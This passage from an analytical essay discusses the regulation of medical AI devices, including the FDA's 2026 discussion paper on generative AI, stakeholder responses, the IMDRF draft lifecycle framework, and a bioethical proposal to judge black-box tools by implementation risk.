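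These plans let manufacturers repair drift quickly without anyone having to interpret the model. However, each retrained network may have learned a new shortcut, and the tests cover only the faults that the plan's writers anticipated. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is about 64%, assuming the results are independent. A good plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test data.

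### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI is harder to fit into such a plan because nobody can list all its inputs and outputs. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in which it asks for comments. The document has no legal force and is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy.

The paper suggests judging risk on two axes, namely how independently a function acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The first axis runs from neutral information, through advice that directs someone to act, to actions under a clinician's supervision and finally to fully autonomous action. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, gives some of the paper's examples:

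| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to seek emergency care for chest pain |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

The grid depends on a function's role, not on how readable its model is. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another legal briefing, explains that advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should". According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. This is sensible, because a patient told to take four more units of insulin may act before talking to anyone.

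The paper bases its approach to testing on how medicine assesses doctors, whom examiners cannot test on every case they might meet. Manufacturers would first test the finished device, not just the language model inside it, on up to ten kinds of ability, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. Refusing too often and sending everyone to the emergency department would both count as failures. Manufacturers would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, using past patient records, silent trials and, for some devices, randomised trials.

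The analogy with doctors is limited because a language model that passes a pharmacology exam may still contradict itself when a patient says "big heart" instead of "cardiomegaly", which a doctor who passed would be unlikely to do. The paper also allows a language model to grade the answers if the grader is independent of the manufacturer and of the tested model's developer. Models from different companies may still make the same errors, so clinicians would need to check the grader on cases where both models agree.

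### Less evidence before release

The paper's most consequential question is whether FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for more monitoring once it is on the market. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, which its author proposed to FDA in 2024. It argues that a premarket study tests only one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

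Both points are correct, but monitoring usually catches those failures only after they reach patients. The trade is therefore reasonable for a tool that suggests creams for a rash, where mistakes are mild and soon obvious, but much riskier for one that decides who needs emergency care. US hospitals also lack a shared system for counting AI errors, a gap that the FDA's project with ECRI has only begun to address. Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence FDA would expect in each part of the grid, so manufacturers cannot tell where the agency might allow the trade.

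Updates raise a related problem, because device makers often rent their language models from other companies, which may change them. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including training data sources, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. Developers have little incentive to disclose this information voluntarily, but the EU's AI Act requires them to disclose some information to device makers.

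Manufacturers can also limit what the language model does. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a product that FDA cleared in December 2025, as conversation on the outside and a fixed protocol on the inside. If the protocol alone makes the clinical decision, a strange sentence from the model cannot change the decision directly, although the model could still misunderstand what a patient says. (MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so it may not count products like this one.)

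### Responses from doctors and industry

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors asked FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. This argument is strong for the model, which a doctor cannot inspect or test on thousands of patients. But a hospital still controls its staffing, scanners and use of the tool, so it cannot pass on all the responsibility.

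The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI. In 2025, its delegates also called for clinical AI to be explainable, according to the AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*. No current method reliably explains a large language model's answer, so a strict explainability requirement could exclude the devices FDA is trying to accommodate.

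In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two manufacturers could place similar products differently. It also opposes sudden jumps in requirements between neighbouring parts of the grid, which could encourage manufacturers to design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. Both changes would make the framework safer and easier to follow.

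The Chamber objects to testing for general "competency" and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device will perform. This is a good objection because language models perform so unevenly, although task-specific tests can miss what happens when a conversation moves to another subject. The Chamber also asks FDA not to assume that tools for patients are riskier than tools for clinicians. The Chamber is right that a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment poses little danger. But when a tool tells a patient to change a dose today, no clinician is there to catch the 3 or 6 errors out of 10 in the X-ray example, and the patient is unlikely to catch them.

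### The international draft framework

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which regulators from many countries coordinate their approaches, published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* in April 2026. The draft covers a device's life from planning to withdrawal. It is neither regulation nor guidance, and each country can decide how much of it to adopt.

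The draft treats the "black box" nature of some models as a source of risk that manufacturers should manage. It also lists risks from the controls, including "verification fatigue" in people who must keep checking outputs, and the gradual loss of clinical knowledge. According to the draft, some of these problems develop slowly and may not appear in testing. If a safety case assumes that clinicians will catch 60% of a model's misses, that share should therefore be measured again after a year or two of use.

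The draft's vocabulary can mislead readers looking for a rule about readable models. The draft first defines interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose, then as users' ability to understand how the device reached that output. A clearly labelled score from an opaque network could satisfy the first definition but not the second.

### Judging tools by implementation risk

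The bioethicists Jemima Allen, Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu think hospitals should stop using interpretability as the test for introducing an AI system. In *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?*, they argue that generative AI may be impossible to make interpretable, and propose judging black-box tools by implementation risk, the risk of using a particular tool for a particular purpose.

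A hospital would assess whether a tool is technically robust and feasible to introduce, and how its likely harms compare with its benefits. It would then treat a minimal-risk tool as standard practice, a moderate-risk tool as an innovation that needs extra oversight, and a high-risk tool as an experiment. The main example is a language model that helps patients give informed consent to surgery. The same model could fall into a higher-risk category if a hospital used it to choose the operation.

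This approach has a clear advantage over a general rule against opaque models because it directs the most scrutiny to the uses that could do the most harm. It also resembles the FDA's grid in that neither depends on how a model works.

A hospital has to estimate the risk before it can choose a category, and opacity makes that estimate less certain. Suppose an additive model and a neural network are each tested on 3,000 patients without a serious failure. By the rule of three, either could still fail in up to 1 in 1,000 cases. Reviewers can read the additive model's graphs and correct a dangerous pattern that affects too few patients to show up in the test. They cannot do this for the network, so its remaining risk is less certain even though the test results are identical. Interpretability is therefore part of the evidence about implementation risk.

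Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu could reply that a hospital should put a tool in a higher category when its risk is uncertain. That would preserve their framework and favor readable models wherever they exist. An opaque tool for a dangerous task might also remain experimental for a long time, because ruling out rare faults requires studying so many patients.
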